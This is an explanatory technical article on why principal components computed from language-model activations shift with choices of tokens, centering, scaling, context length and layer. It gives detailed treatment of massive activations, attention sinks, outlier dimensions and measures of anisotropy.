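# Practical instability of principal components in language-model activations

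## Principal components and when they are unique

Principal component analysis (PCA) summarizes data that vary in many dimensions. It finds the direction along which the data points spread out most, then the direction of greatest spread at right angles to that one, and so on until no dimensions remain. Researchers apply PCA to a language model's activations, the vectors of numbers that the model computes between its input text and its output. One activation can have thousands of coordinates. If a few of the directions PCA finds, called principal components, capture most of the variation, researchers can plot them and try to name them.

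For a fixed matrix, principal components are unique up to sign if the eigenvalues are distinct. But running PCA on a language model involves choosing the matrix: which tokens to include, which point to use as the origin, how to scale the coordinates, how much text to sample, and which checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from some moment in its training) to run. Changing any of these may rotate the components, sometimes by a degree or two and sometimes beyond recognition. The causes differ, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

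### From activations to components

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector of d numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer adds its output to each token's running vector, called the residual stream. An activation is the residual-stream vector for one token at one layer. Stacking n activations as rows gives an n × d matrix X.

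Now subtract the mean activation from every row and call the result X̃. The covariance matrix is

Σ = X̃ᵀX̃ / n,

a d × d table whose diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate and whose other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. For any unit vector v, the variance of the data along v equals vᵀΣv. The v that makes this number largest is an eigenvector of Σ, meaning a vector that the matrix stretches without turning: Σv = λv. The factor λ is the eigenvalue, and it equals the variance along v. Put the eigenvalues in descending order, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d, and the matching unit eigenvectors v₁, v₂, …, v_d are the principal components. The projection of a centered activation onto a component is its score.

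*Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD* (Feucht, 2026), an explainer on neural-network activations, works through a two-dimensional example. The points come from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix [0.9, −0.8; −0.8, 3.5], where the semicolon separates the rows. The matrix has eigenvalues 3.73 and 0.67. Its first principal component is (−0.27, 0.96), which is tilted about 16 degrees from the second axis and carries 85% of the total variance. Feucht sampled 800 points and estimated the matrix as [0.95, −0.88; −0.88, 3.43]. The first component of this estimate is tilted about 17.6 degrees, so sampling moved it by less than two degrees.

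Most software computes the principal components with the singular value decomposition (SVD), which factors the centered data as X̃ = USVᵀ. The columns of U and of V are orthonormal (unit length, at right angles to each other), and S is diagonal with non-negative entries s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, the singular values. Substituting into the definition gives Σ = VS²Vᵀ / n, so the columns of V are the principal components and λᵢ = sᵢ²/n. The SVD avoids forming Σ, but it leaves the same freedom in choosing V as there is in choosing the eigenvectors of Σ. Unlike the definition used here, *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2021) defines the sample covariance matrix without subtracting a mean, which gives the same matrix only if the data already average to zero.

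### The exact statement

Because Σ is symmetric, it always has d orthonormal eigenvectors. If λⱼ differs from every other eigenvalue, exactly two unit vectors satisfy Σv = λⱼv, namely vⱼ and −vⱼ. If m eigenvalues are equal, the solutions for that shared value form an m-dimensional subspace. The subspace is unique, but any orthonormal basis of it is an equally valid set of components.

Any two orthonormal bases of the same subspace differ only by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, perhaps with a reflection). *Sign and Basis Invariant Networks for Spectral Graph Representation Learning* (Lim, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) gives a short proof. Let V and W be two matrices whose orthonormal columns span the same m-dimensional subspace. Then VVᵀ = WWᵀ, since both are the orthogonal projection onto that subspace. Set Q = VᵀW. Then QᵀQ = WᵀVVᵀW = WᵀWWᵀW = I, so Q is orthogonal, and VQ = VVᵀW = WWᵀW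 = W. When m = 1, Q can only be 1 or −1, which is the familiar sign flip.

The condition applies to each component separately. Take a 3 × 3 covariance matrix with 4, 1 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first component is (1, 0, 0), unique up to sign, even though the other two eigenvalues are equal. The lower right 2 × 2 block is the identity matrix, which maps every vector to itself, so every unit vector in the plane of the last two coordinates is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. The pair (0, cos θ, sin θ) and (0, −sin θ, cos θ) can therefore serve as the second and third components for any angle θ. The data spread equally in all directions of this plane, but a program will still return one of these pairs.

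Exact ties almost never turn up in sampled data. As Szwagier and Pennec (2023), in *The curse of isotropy*, point out, the eigenvalues of a sample covariance matrix are almost surely distinct, which means that the matrix in hand nearly always meets the textbook condition. This is less reassuring than it sounds. What matters in practice is the eigengap, the difference between an eigenvalue and its nearest neighbor, and Chen and colleagues show why with a pair of 2 × 2 matrices:

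[1 + ε, 0; 0, 1 − ε] and [1, ε; ε, 1].

With ε = 0.001, corresponding entries of the two matrices differ by at most 0.001. The matrices also have the same eigenvalues, 1.001 and 0.999, so their eigenvalue plots are identical. Yet the first component of the left-hand matrix is (1, 0), while the first component of the right-hand matrix is (1, 1)/√2, which is 45 degrees away. The angle stays the same for smaller ε, because the eigengap is 2ε and shrinks at the same rate as the difference between the matrices. Each matrix has components that are unique up to sign, but a small error in the entries can still change them greatly. An analyst faces much the same problem when eigenvalues are near-degenerate, meaning that their gap is no larger than the error in estimating them.

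### What people mean by "stable"

Calling a principal component stable can mean that the same program returns the same vector from the same matrix, that fresh data from the same population would give a similar vector, or that the population's own component would change little under a different choice of tokens, origin or scaling. A component can be stable in any one of these senses and not in the others.

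Lim and colleagues compared the standard routines for symmetric matrices in NumPy and SciPy, two Python libraries for numerical work. Each routine returned the same eigenvectors on every call, but the NumPy vectors tended to differ from the SciPy ones by a sign or a choice of basis. SciPy's *eigsh*, a routine for large sparse matrices, starts from a random vector, and its signs and bases changed from call to call. Many language-model researchers use PyTorch, whose developers warn in the manual page for *torch.linalg.eigh* that different hardware and software may compute different eigenvectors. They also note that the routine lists eigenvalues in ascending order, so the first principal component is in the last column of the eigenvector matrix.

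The sign of a principal component is arbitrary but easy to fix. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, orient each estimated eigenvector so that its dot product with the true one is not negative. An analyst can do the same with any reference vector. Skipping this step can mirror a plot or reverse the meaning of a high score. A sign convention cannot settle the choice of basis when eigenvalues are equal. Still, for a fixed matrix with well-separated eigenvalues, PCA has one answer apart from sign, whereas a sparse autoencoder (a network trained to rebuild each activation from a few directions out of a large learned dictionary) can learn different directions from different random seeds.

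For the sampling question, we can treat the activations as a sample from a population, such as every token of a certain kind of text at one layer of one model. The population has its own covariance matrix and components, which we estimate from the sample. Szwagier and Pennec drew 25 independent datasets from a two-dimensional normal distribution with equal variance in all directions and computed the components of each. The resulting components were spread evenly over all directions. A single run would have given definite components with distinct eigenvalues, and nothing in it would have shown that the directions were arbitrary. Larger samples would not have helped, because this population has no preferred direction to recover. When the population's eigenvalues do differ, more data bring the estimated components closer to the true ones, and Feucht's 800 points were plenty for eigenvalues as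 far apart as 3.73 and 0.67.

Unlike sampling error, the analyst's choices change the population itself. If a researcher rescales Feucht's distribution by halving the second coordinate, the covariance matrix becomes [0.9, −0.4; −0.4, 0.875] and the first component becomes (0.72, −0.70), which is 30 degrees from the old one. The eigenvalues are well apart before and after the change (1.29 and 0.49 in the new matrix), so a million fresh samples would reproduce either answer almost exactly. Both answers are correct, because each gives the direction of greatest spread in its own system of units. Resampling cannot reveal this dependence, and the only way to see it is to make the other choice and run the analysis again.

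### Measuring agreement

The usual measure of similarity between two single components u and v is the absolute cosine |u·v|. It equals 1 when they lie on the same line and 0 when they are at right angles, and the absolute value removes the arbitrary sign. High values can make the components look slightly closer than they are, since 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees and 0.9 to about 26 degrees.

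The absolute cosine is misleading when components swap order or mix. Suppose one analysis returns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and another returns (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2. Every cosine between the two sets has absolute value 0.71, which looks like mediocre agreement, although both pairs span the same plane. Comparing subspaces requires a measure that doesn't depend on the choice of basis, such as principal angles.

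If the columns of two d × k matrices U and V are the k components from each analysis, the singular values σ₁ ≥ … ≥ σₖ of UᵀV all lie between 0 and 1, and the principal angles between the two subspaces are θᵢ = arccos σᵢ. The first, θ₁, is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. θ₂ is the smallest angle when each subspace is restricted to directions perpendicular to its vector in that pair, and so on up to θₖ. Rotating either basis within its own subspace does not change the singular values of UᵀV, so the angles stay the same.

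Subspace overlap condenses the angles into one number:

overlap = ‖UᵀV‖²_F / k = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₖ) / k,

where ‖·‖²_F means the sum of the squared entries. It is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. An identity in the proof by Yu and colleagues links it to the sines that perturbation theorems use: the squared sines of the principal angles add up to k − ‖UᵀV‖²_F, so one minus the overlap is their average. Like any average, it can hide things. With k = 10, an overlap of 0.9 could mean that nine directions agree perfectly and the tenth is missing altogether, or that all ten have turned by 18 degrees. Reporting the largest principal angle as well settles which.

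A baseline for these numbers is the cosine between a fixed unit vector in d dimensions and a random one. This cosine has the same distribution as one coordinate of a random unit vector. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d. For large d, a coordinate is close to normally distributed with standard deviation 1/√d, so its mean absolute value is about √(2/(πd)). With d = 4,096, a common width for a residual stream, the standard deviation is 1/64 and the expected absolute cosine is about 0.012.

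The subspace baseline follows from the same fact. UᵀV has k² entries, each with an expected square of 1/d when the subspaces are random, so the expected overlap is (k²/d)/k = k/d. When d is 4,096, random subspaces with 10 components each overlap by 0.0024 on average, and those with 100 components by 0.024. At k = 2,048 the expected overlap is 0.5, so a measured overlap of 0.5 is no better than chance.

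In so many dimensions, two directions can be more similar than chance would predict and still be nearly perpendicular. An absolute cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations from zero, so it is unlikely to be luck, but the two directions are still 84 degrees apart. Comparing a component with 100 random directions and keeping the best match also raises the absolute cosine expected by chance from 0.012 to about 0.04. Uniformly random directions are an easy baseline to beat for activations, whose variance can be concentrated in a few directions. Two analyses of unrelated text may share a leading component because the model's activations have a large variance in that direction regardless of the input.

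### What a wrong component costs

How much this instability matters depends on how the components are used. Many researchers use the first two as the axes of a plot. If these two rotate within their plane, the plot rotates and any interpretation of its horizontal axis no longer holds, but the distances between points and the clusters stay the same. If a third component replaces one of the two, the distances and clusters can change as well.

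Instability matters more when a researcher uses a single component as a concept direction. The researcher takes the component to represent something like sentiment or truthfulness, treats its scores as measurements of that concept, and may add the vector to the model's activations to steer its output. The claim then depends entirely on one vector, including its sign. If that vector is an arbitrary mixture of two directions with nearly equal variance, its label is wrong and adding it shifts the activations along both directions.

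Compression, where one keeps the scores on the top k components and discards the rest, is far more forgiving. Only the subspace counts. Even a near tie between λₖ and λₖ₊₁, which leaves it unclear which direction belongs inside, costs almost no variance, because the candidates carry nearly the same amount. (Whether the discarded direction mattered to the model is another question, and variance alone cannot answer it.)

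Some methods use the whole covariance matrix rather than individual components. According to Feucht, ROME, which edits facts in a model, uses the inverse of an uncentered covariance matrix built from 100,000 sampled vectors, and LEACE, which erases a concept from activations, uses the inverse square root of the covariance matrix. Both inverses are the same whichever basis a program picks within a tied subspace, but they still depend on which activations were used to compute the matrix.

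## Choosing which tokens to include

Leaving one token out of a 512-token text can change the first principal component completely. In many transformers, the first token's activation has a norm hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. Because PCA uses squared distances, this single point can contribute more variance than all the others combined. The first component then points toward that token's activation and reflects little of how ordinary activations vary.

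### Massive activations and attention sinks

The extra length comes from massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few fixed coordinates of the residual stream. They occur on only a few tokens, usually the first token or a delimiter such as a period or a line break. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, identifies three such coordinates in each of three open models: 138, 378 and 447 in GPT-2, 130, 357 and 966 in Pythia-410M, and 788, 1384 and 4062 in Llama-3-8B. The first token is often a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token that the software puts in front of every text, but massive activations also occur without one. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found them on the first token of Qwen3-4B, which has no BOS token, across inputs from several tasks.

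Massive activations mostly occur in the middle of the network. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them through Llama and Qwen models, counting each layer's attention and feed-forward halves as separate blocks. One or two early blocks add the extreme values, and one or a few late blocks cancel them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. In Qwen3-8B, which has 72 blocks, the massive activations appear at block 14 and disappear at blocks 70 and 72. In Llama 3 8B, they last until the final block, block 64. The blocks in between also add to the residual stream, but their contributions to the affected coordinates are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so the massive values hardly change.

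In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues found that the feed-forward block responsible for massive activations computes roughly gₖ(s·h)² for each affected coordinate k. Here h is the normalized activation entering the block, gₖ is a large constant, and s is a fixed direction that is nearly the same for all the affected coordinates. An activation that lines up with s therefore makes all of these coordinates large at once, in nearly fixed ratios. As a result, massive activations on different tokens point in almost the same direction, and their variance is concentrated in one principal component.

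The tokens that carry massive activations are often attention sinks as well. An attention head assigns each token a set of weights over that token and the ones before it, and the weights must add up to one. Many heads put most of this weight on the first token regardless of its meaning. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the first token received 46.7% of all attention on average and 83% in one layer, according to figures from Qiu and colleagues that Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) quote in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*

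Sun and colleagues trace the connection between massive activations and attention sinks to normalization. The models they studied rescale every activation to the same length before each block, which turns a massive activation into a nearly constant vector with only a few large entries. Attention heads can use this vector as a fixed target. But sinks can exist without massive activations. Sun and colleagues suppressed the massive activations by changing the normalization, and the sinks remained. When Li held the three massive coordinates of Llama-3-8B at zero or at their median, average attention to the BOS token fell from 0.675 to 0.049. The same intervention left the sinks of GPT-2 and Pythia-410M in place (0.547 to 0.550 and 0.640 to 0.713). Li tested only eight sequences, though the contrast is large. PCA on the residual stream depends on the lengths of the activations, which can't be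 reliably inferred from an attention map.

### A bound on the first singular value

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove that one long activation forces a large first singular value. Let X hold the T activations of one text as rows, without subtracting a mean, and let x₀ be the row for the BOS token. Write M = ‖x₀‖² for its squared norm and R for the sum of the squared norms of all other rows. If θᵢ is the angle between x₀ and xᵢ, define the alignment

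α = (1/R) Σ ‖xᵢ‖² cos²θᵢ,

where the sum runs over all rows except x₀. The alignment is 0 if every other activation is perpendicular to x₀ and 1 if they all lie along the same line. Theorem 1 states that

σ₁² ≥ M + αR.

The squared singular value σ₁² is the maximum of ‖Xv‖² over all unit vectors v, so any unit vector v gives a lower bound. For v = x₀/‖x₀‖, the first row contributes ‖x₀‖² = M and each other row contributes ‖xᵢ‖² cos²θᵢ, which add up to a lower bound of M + αR.

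Corollary 2 turns this into statements about the whole spectrum. The squared singular values add up to M + R, the sum of all squared entries of X. With c = M/R, it follows that

- σ₁² is at least (c + α)/(1 − α) times the sum of all the other squared singular values;
- the share p₁ = σ₁²/(M + R), which Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues call anisotropy, is at least p = (c + α)/(c + 1);
- the entropy H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, where pⱼ is the share of the j-th squared singular value, is at most −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) + (1 − p) log(r − 1), where r is the rank of X.

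The entropy is low when a few directions hold nearly all the variance. If one direction holds a share p, the entropy is highest when the remaining 1 − p is spread evenly over the other r − 1 directions.

Suppose a text has 512 tokens, one with norm 100 and 511 with norm 1. Then M = 10,000, R = 511 and c is about 19.6. Even with α = 0, the first squared singular value is at least 10,000/10,511, or about 95%, of the total. The entropy is at most 0.72 bits, whereas 512 equal singular values would give 9 bits.

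The theorem bounds only the size of σ₁, but a similar calculation limits how far the leading direction can be from x₀. If φ is the angle between them, then ‖Xv‖² for v = x₀/‖x₀‖ equals M + αR and is at most σ₁² cos²φ + σ₂² sin²φ. Since σ₁² ≤ M + R and σ₂² ≤ R, this gives sin²φ ≤ R/M. In the example, the leading direction is within about 13 degrees of the long activation, however the other 511 are arranged. If the long activation's norm were 1,000, the limit would be 1.3 degrees.

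Real models come close to the bound. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran Pythia 410M and 6.9B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 7B and Bloom 1.7B on the roughly 7,500 grade-school math problems in the GSM8K training set, cutting prompts at 1,024 tokens. The norm of the BOS activation jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, usually within the first few layers. At the same depth, the entropy fell below 0.5 bits and the BOS token received at least 30% of the attention in nearly all heads. Layer-to-layer changes in BOS norm and in entropy had an average correlation of −0.9 across models. The correlation between BOS norm and sinks was weaker, at 0.58. Code, web text and harder math problems produced very similar curves. In Pythia 410M, the bounds were nearly exact in the middle layers, even without α.

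In a test of the cause, removing the feed-forward contribution to the BOS token in the first layer of Llama 3 8B kept entropy at 0.4–0.5 bits instead of letting it fall to 0.02, and reduced the share of heads with a sink from 0.85–1.0 to zero. The BOS norm stayed within twice that of the other tokens. (For the intact model, the paper's text gives a ratio of about 100, but a figure caption gives about 1,000.) The plots label the measure normalized entropy while the text gives values in bits, so the contrast between 0.4–0.5 and 0.02 is more reliable than either value alone. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, the massive activations build up in more than one stage, and removing a single stage only partly restored the entropy.

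### Centering and context length

The theorem concerns an uncentered matrix, whereas PCA subtracts the mean first. Subtracting the mean hardly shortens the long activation, because one token in 512 has little influence on the mean.

Suppose a fraction f of the activations sit at one distant point, and let D be the distance from this point to the mean of the others. The overall mean lies on the line between the two, at distance fD from the mean of the ordinary activations and (1 − f)D from the distant point. The separation therefore adds

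f·(1 − f)²D² + (1 − f)·f²D² = f(1 − f)D²

to the variance along this line. In the example, f = 1/512 and D is about 100, so the separation adds about 19.5. If the other activations have norm 1 and average to zero, their total variance over all directions is about 1. The first component still holds at least 95% of the variance after centering.

At 8,192 tokens, the same activation adds only about 1.2, because f is 16 times smaller. The table gives the share of total variance that comes from the first token under the same assumptions. The first component accounts for at least that share.

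| Tokens per text | First token of norm 100 | First token of norm 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 98.7% | 99.99% |
| 512 | 95.1% | 99.95% |
| 2,048 | 83.0% | 99.8% |
| 8,192 | 55.0% | 99.2% |
| 32,768 | 23.4% | 96.8% |

Adding more texts of the same length doesn't fix the problem, because each text adds its own first token and f, the fraction of activations that come from first tokens, stays the same. A million activations pooled from 512-token texts have the same problem as the activations from a single text.

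The massive direction can be the first component with even 23% of the variance, because the ordinary variance is spread over many directions. It stops being the first component roughly when f(1 − f)D² drops below the largest variance of the ordinary activations along any one direction. If that variance is 0.2, this happens at about 50,000 tokens for a norm of 100 and at about 5 million for a norm of 1,000. Near that point, the two eigenvalues are almost equal, and the first component may be any mixture of the massive direction and an ordinary one. So two researchers who run the same model on the same documents but cut them at different lengths could correctly report different first components.

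Changing the layer can have a similar effect. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the ratio of the BOS token's norm to the other tokens' norms falls from over 1,000 to below 10 in the last layers. With a ratio of 10 and 512 tokens, the BOS token would account for 16% of the variance, and an ordinary direction could easily become the first principal component.

### What to drop

The simplest remedy is to run the model on the full text and leave the first token's activation out of the covariance matrix, which discards only one activation in 512. Deleting the BOS token from the input instead may not help, because another token then becomes the first, and an ordinary first token can also carry a massive activation, as in Qwen3-4B. Erasing the massive coordinates inside the model is worse. When Li did that, the prediction loss more than doubled in all three models, so the remaining activations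 came from a badly damaged network.

Dropping the first token does not remove massive activations elsewhere in the text. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, Kim, Shin and Park (2026) selected an average of about 6.7 attention sinks beyond the first position in each 512-token sample, of which 43–45% were delimiters such as periods, commas and newlines. In another test, they inserted an end-of-text marker halfway through the input, as happens when software packs several documents into one sequence. In their standard Pythia-410M, the marker was the strongest sink 91% of the time. These tests measured attention, and some sinks may not have massive activations. But if one in ten 512-token texts had a single remaining activation of norm 100, these activations would add a variance of 1.95, nearly twice that of all the ordinary activations combined.

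Filtering by norm catches long activations wherever they occur. The cutoff should be a multiple of the median norm at that layer, because absolute norms can be misleading. In Gemma 7B, for instance, all norms start high, and some activations become relatively long because the norms of the other tokens shrink. When the long and ordinary activations form clearly separate groups, cutoffs of 10 and 50 times the median remove the same tokens. In the late layers the groups overlap, so the choice of cutoff is arbitrary and can change the components. Filtering also discards any meaningful token that has a long activation. Filtering each layer separately may leave different tokens at different layers, so it is better to choose one list of tokens and use it at every layer.

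Another option is to keep every token but divide each activation by its norm. Each activation is then at most 2 away from the mean of the others, so one token in 512 adds at most 4/512, or about 0.008, to a total variance that cannot exceed 1. This discards the lengths, so the components describe only how the directions of activations vary. That may be what the analyst wants, since many models also normalize activations before each block, although they then scale each coordinate by a learned weight. Normalizing does not remove coordinates that are large on most tokens.

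Researchers can also analyze a single position, such as the last token of every prompt. This excludes the massive activation at the start and all other differences between positions. However, collecting 10,000 activations this way requires 10,000 prompts rather than 20 texts of 512 tokens, and the result applies only to that position. If every prompt ends with the same delimiter, the chosen position could also have massive activations. The BOS position would not work, because the BOS token can attend only to itself and so has the same activation in every text.

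Keeping all the tokens and starting at the second component can give the wrong directions, because components must be perpendicular to each other. The second component therefore cannot point toward the massive activation, even if ordinary activations vary partly in that direction. If the true leading direction of the ordinary activations has a cosine of 0.3 with the massive one, the second component is off by at least about 17 degrees. For a general description of the activations, filtering tokens by norm with one fixed list seems the best default, because it removes few tokens and makes no assumption about where they are.

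### Finding the fault in the scores

A histogram of scores on the first component usually reveals the problem. In the 512-token example, the first token scores about 99.8, while the others cluster around −0.2. A plot of score against token position shows a tall spike at the start, perhaps with a few more at delimiters.

One numerical check is the share of a component's sum of squared scores that comes from the 1% of tokens with the largest squared scores. This share is about 8% for normally distributed scores and close to 100% for a component that a massive activation controls. Large entries in the component itself can also point to a massive activation. In Llama-3-8B, large entries at coordinates 788, 1384 and 4062 would be a strong hint. Running PCA again without the extreme-scoring tokens tests the suspicion. If the absolute cosine between the old and new first components is near 1, those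 tokens were not responsible for the original component.

Split-half agreement, which compares results from two halves of the data, will not reveal that the first component describes only one token per text. Shi and colleagues found that the norm and direction of the massive activation in Qwen3-4B stay nearly constant across inputs, so both halves would give the same first component, which may be the most reproducible one in the analysis.

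### Architectures with smaller massive activations

Some newer models have attention gates, which shrink massive activations. The gate multiplies each coordinate of the attention output by a learned number between 0 and 1, so a head can add almost nothing to the residual stream without relying on a sink. In an experiment by Qiu and colleagues, the gate cut attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% and the largest activation value from about 1,053 to about 94. Qwen3-Next and Kimi K3 both use gated attention.

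Kim and colleagues measured the residual stream on sixteen 512-token samples. In a Qwen model with about 1 billion parameters, the largest activation norm, averaged over samples and layers, was 11,854.5 without the gate and 146.3 with it. The largest single coordinate fell from 17,536 to 378. The effect was smaller in Pythia-410M, where the average largest norm fell from 379.2 to 108.4. The two Pythia models came from matched training runs, and the gated one predicted text slightly better.

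Whether this is enough to stop one activation from dominating the first component depends on the lengths of the other activations. In a 512-token text, one activation contributes more than half the variance if it is over about 23 times (√512) as long as each of the others. In the gated Qwen model, that would require a typical norm below about 6.5. Kim and colleagues do not report typical norms for this model, and their spectral analysis covers attention outputs, so the effect on residual-stream PCA remains untested. The gate also has to learn to close. In models with about 1 million parameters, Rizwan and colleagues found that gating halved the largest activation, from 74.9 to 36.2, but the effect on sinks was smaller than the variation between random seeds. Their gates were still mostly open after 1,500 training steps.

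Other changes to the architecture have been less effective. The GPT OSS models give each head a learned way to place attention on no token at all, yet Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues observed massive activations at the BOS token. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) split the residual stream into a part for intermediate work and a protected part from which the model makes its prediction. In a model with 290 million parameters, the protected part also developed an outlier coordinate. This coordinate averaged 7.0 times the size of the median coordinate, compared with 28.3 times in a standard model, but it was 3.4 times as large on the first token as on average. Normalizing the vectors that attention heads compare reduced the ratio to the median coordinate to 6.8 and removed the concentration on the first token.

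The problem in Vemula's standard model was different because its largest coordinate was about as large on the average token as on the first (a ratio of 1.01). Dropping the first token would therefore have had little effect on it.

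## Handling outlier dimensions and anisotropy

An outlier dimension, or rogue dimension, is a coordinate that is large on almost every token. Most transformers seem to have a few. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports a handful in every model it covers, with values 10 to 100 times the median coordinate's.

An outlier dimension can have a large mean, a large variance or both, but only the variance affects ordinary PCA, which subtracts the mean first. A coordinate that equals 180 on every token becomes zero after this step, while one that averages zero but often reaches 20 or −20 keeps its full variance and can determine the first principal component almost entirely.

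### How one coordinate becomes a component

Suppose the activations have 1,000 uncorrelated coordinates, of which 999 have variance 1 and one has variance 100. The total variance is 1,099, so the high-variance coordinate accounts for only 9% of it. That coordinate is still the first principal component, because the first component is the single direction with the most variance, and every direction within the other 999 coordinates has variance 1.

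Correlations among the other coordinates can change the order of the components. If every pair of the 999 has correlation ρ, the variance along the direction that weights them all equally is 1 + 998ρ, which exceeds 100 once ρ is above 0.099. So a weak correlation can push the outlier dimension into second place if hundreds of coordinates share it. When ρ is near 0.099, the two largest eigenvalues are nearly equal.

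The outlier dimension may also correlate with the other coordinates, which tilts the first component away from its axis. Let a be the variance of the outlier dimension and μ the largest variance of the remaining coordinates along any one direction. If a is larger than μ, the angle φ between the first component and the axis satisfies

tan φ ≤ √(μ/a).

The first component lies in a plane spanned by the axis and some unit direction u within the other coordinates. In this plane the covariance matrix is [a, c; c, m], where m is the variance along u and c is the covariance between the coordinates along the axis and u. A larger c tilts the leading eigenvector further from the axis, but c cannot exceed √(am). At that limit the eigenvector is proportional to (√a, √m), so tan φ = √(m/a). Since m is at most μ, tan φ is at most √(μ/a).

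With a = 100 and μ = 1, the first component is within 5.7 degrees of the outlier dimension's axis, even if the other coordinates predict that dimension perfectly. If μ is 50 instead, the angle can be as large as 35 degrees, and many coordinates could contribute to the component.

Two outlier dimensions with variances of 100 and 98 are also nearly tied. A correlation of 0.01 between them rotates the first component about 22 degrees away from the axis of the larger one. In a sample of 10,000 independent activations, chance produces correlations of about that size. The plane containing both axes is far more stable than either component.

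### Measures of anisotropy

Much of the early interest in outlier dimensions came from work on anisotropy, the concentration of activations in a few directions. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured anisotropy as the average cosine similarity between the activations of randomly chosen words in different contexts. This average would be 0 if the activations pointed evenly in all directions. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 through 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh described the activations as lying in a narrow cone.

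Another measure is the largest squared singular value as a share of the sum of all squared singular values, which Ethayarajh also computed for random words as a baseline. Two more measures use the eigenvalues λᵢ of the covariance matrix. The participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², equals 1 if one direction holds all the variance and d if all d directions hold the same amount. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues' shares of their sum, and it equals 1 and d in the same two cases.

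These measures can disagree completely. The table compares two artificial datasets with 1,000 uncorrelated coordinates each. In both, 999 coordinates have mean 0 and variance 1, and only the last coordinate differs.

| Measure | Last coordinate: mean 100, variance 1 | Last coordinate: mean 0, variance 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine similarity | 0.91 | 0 |
| Largest squared singular value, before centering | 91% | 9.1% |
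| Largest squared singular value, after centering | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| Participation ratio, after centering | 1,000 | 110 |
| Effective rank, after centering | 1,000 | 723 |

The dataset with the large mean looks extremely anisotropic by cosine similarity, but it has no preferred direction after centering. The dataset with the large variance has an average cosine similarity of zero, even though a single coordinate determines its first principal component. Testing whether an outlier dimension dominates a principal component therefore requires a measure computed on centered data.

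### Tracing the cone to a few coordinates

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that anisotropy often comes from one to three coordinates. They ran BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, whose activations each have 768 coordinates, on 85,000 tokens from random Wikipedia articles, in inputs of 128 tokens. They then drew 500,000 random pairs of activations. The cosine similarity of two activations x and y is the sum of xᵢyᵢ/(‖x‖‖y‖) over all coordinates i. The average of the i-th term over all pairs is coordinate i's contribution to the anisotropy.

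A single coordinate accounted for at least 99% of the average cosine similarity in layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, and three coordinates accounted for 97% in the last layer of GPT-2. In XLNet's last layer, the top coordinate had a mean of 180.0, while the others averaged −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77. If that coordinate had been constant, the average cosine similarity would have been about 0.99, and centering would have removed its effect entirely.

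Timkey and van Schijndel recognized that a constant offset in similarity would be harmless, so they also tested what drives the differences between pairs. They removed the coordinates that contributed most to the average similarity, then correlated the new similarities with the old ones. After they removed one coordinate from XLNet's last layer, the remaining 767 explained only 3% of the variance in the original similarities. In GPT-2's last layer, the top coordinate supplied 76% of the average similarity, but without it the others still explained 82% of the variance. Removing the top three reduced this to 23%. GPT-2's top coordinate was therefore mostly an offset, and the next two accounted for much of the variation.

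The outlier dimensions in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet had exceptionally high variance as well as large means. Subtracting the mean improved the agreement between cosine similarity and human judgments of word similarity in most models, but not in these two layers. These dimensions could also distort a centered PCA, because centering doesn't reduce their variance.

More recent text encoders differ widely in how much of their variance lies in a single coordinate. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) computed the largest coordinate's share of total variance for 19 encoders, using one vector per sentence. The share exceeded 1% in nine encoders and reached 41% in GPT-2. It predicted how much other similarity measures improved on cosine similarity, with a linear correlation of 0.95 (0.91 without GPT-2). The correlation was almost as high for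 the first principal component's share of variance (0.94), as one would expect if a single coordinate often dominates that component. For the participation ratio, it was only about 0.55.

### What outlier dimensions do

*Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) links outlier dimensions to word frequency. It found that the sizes of BERT's coordinates 308 and 381 on a token correlate far more strongly with how often the token occurs in the training data than the sizes of random coordinates do. The correlation peaks in the early layers for coordinate 308 and in the middle layers for 381. Zeroing both coordinates also removed the vertical stripes in BERT's attention maps, which appear when many tokens attend to the same special token or punctuation mark.

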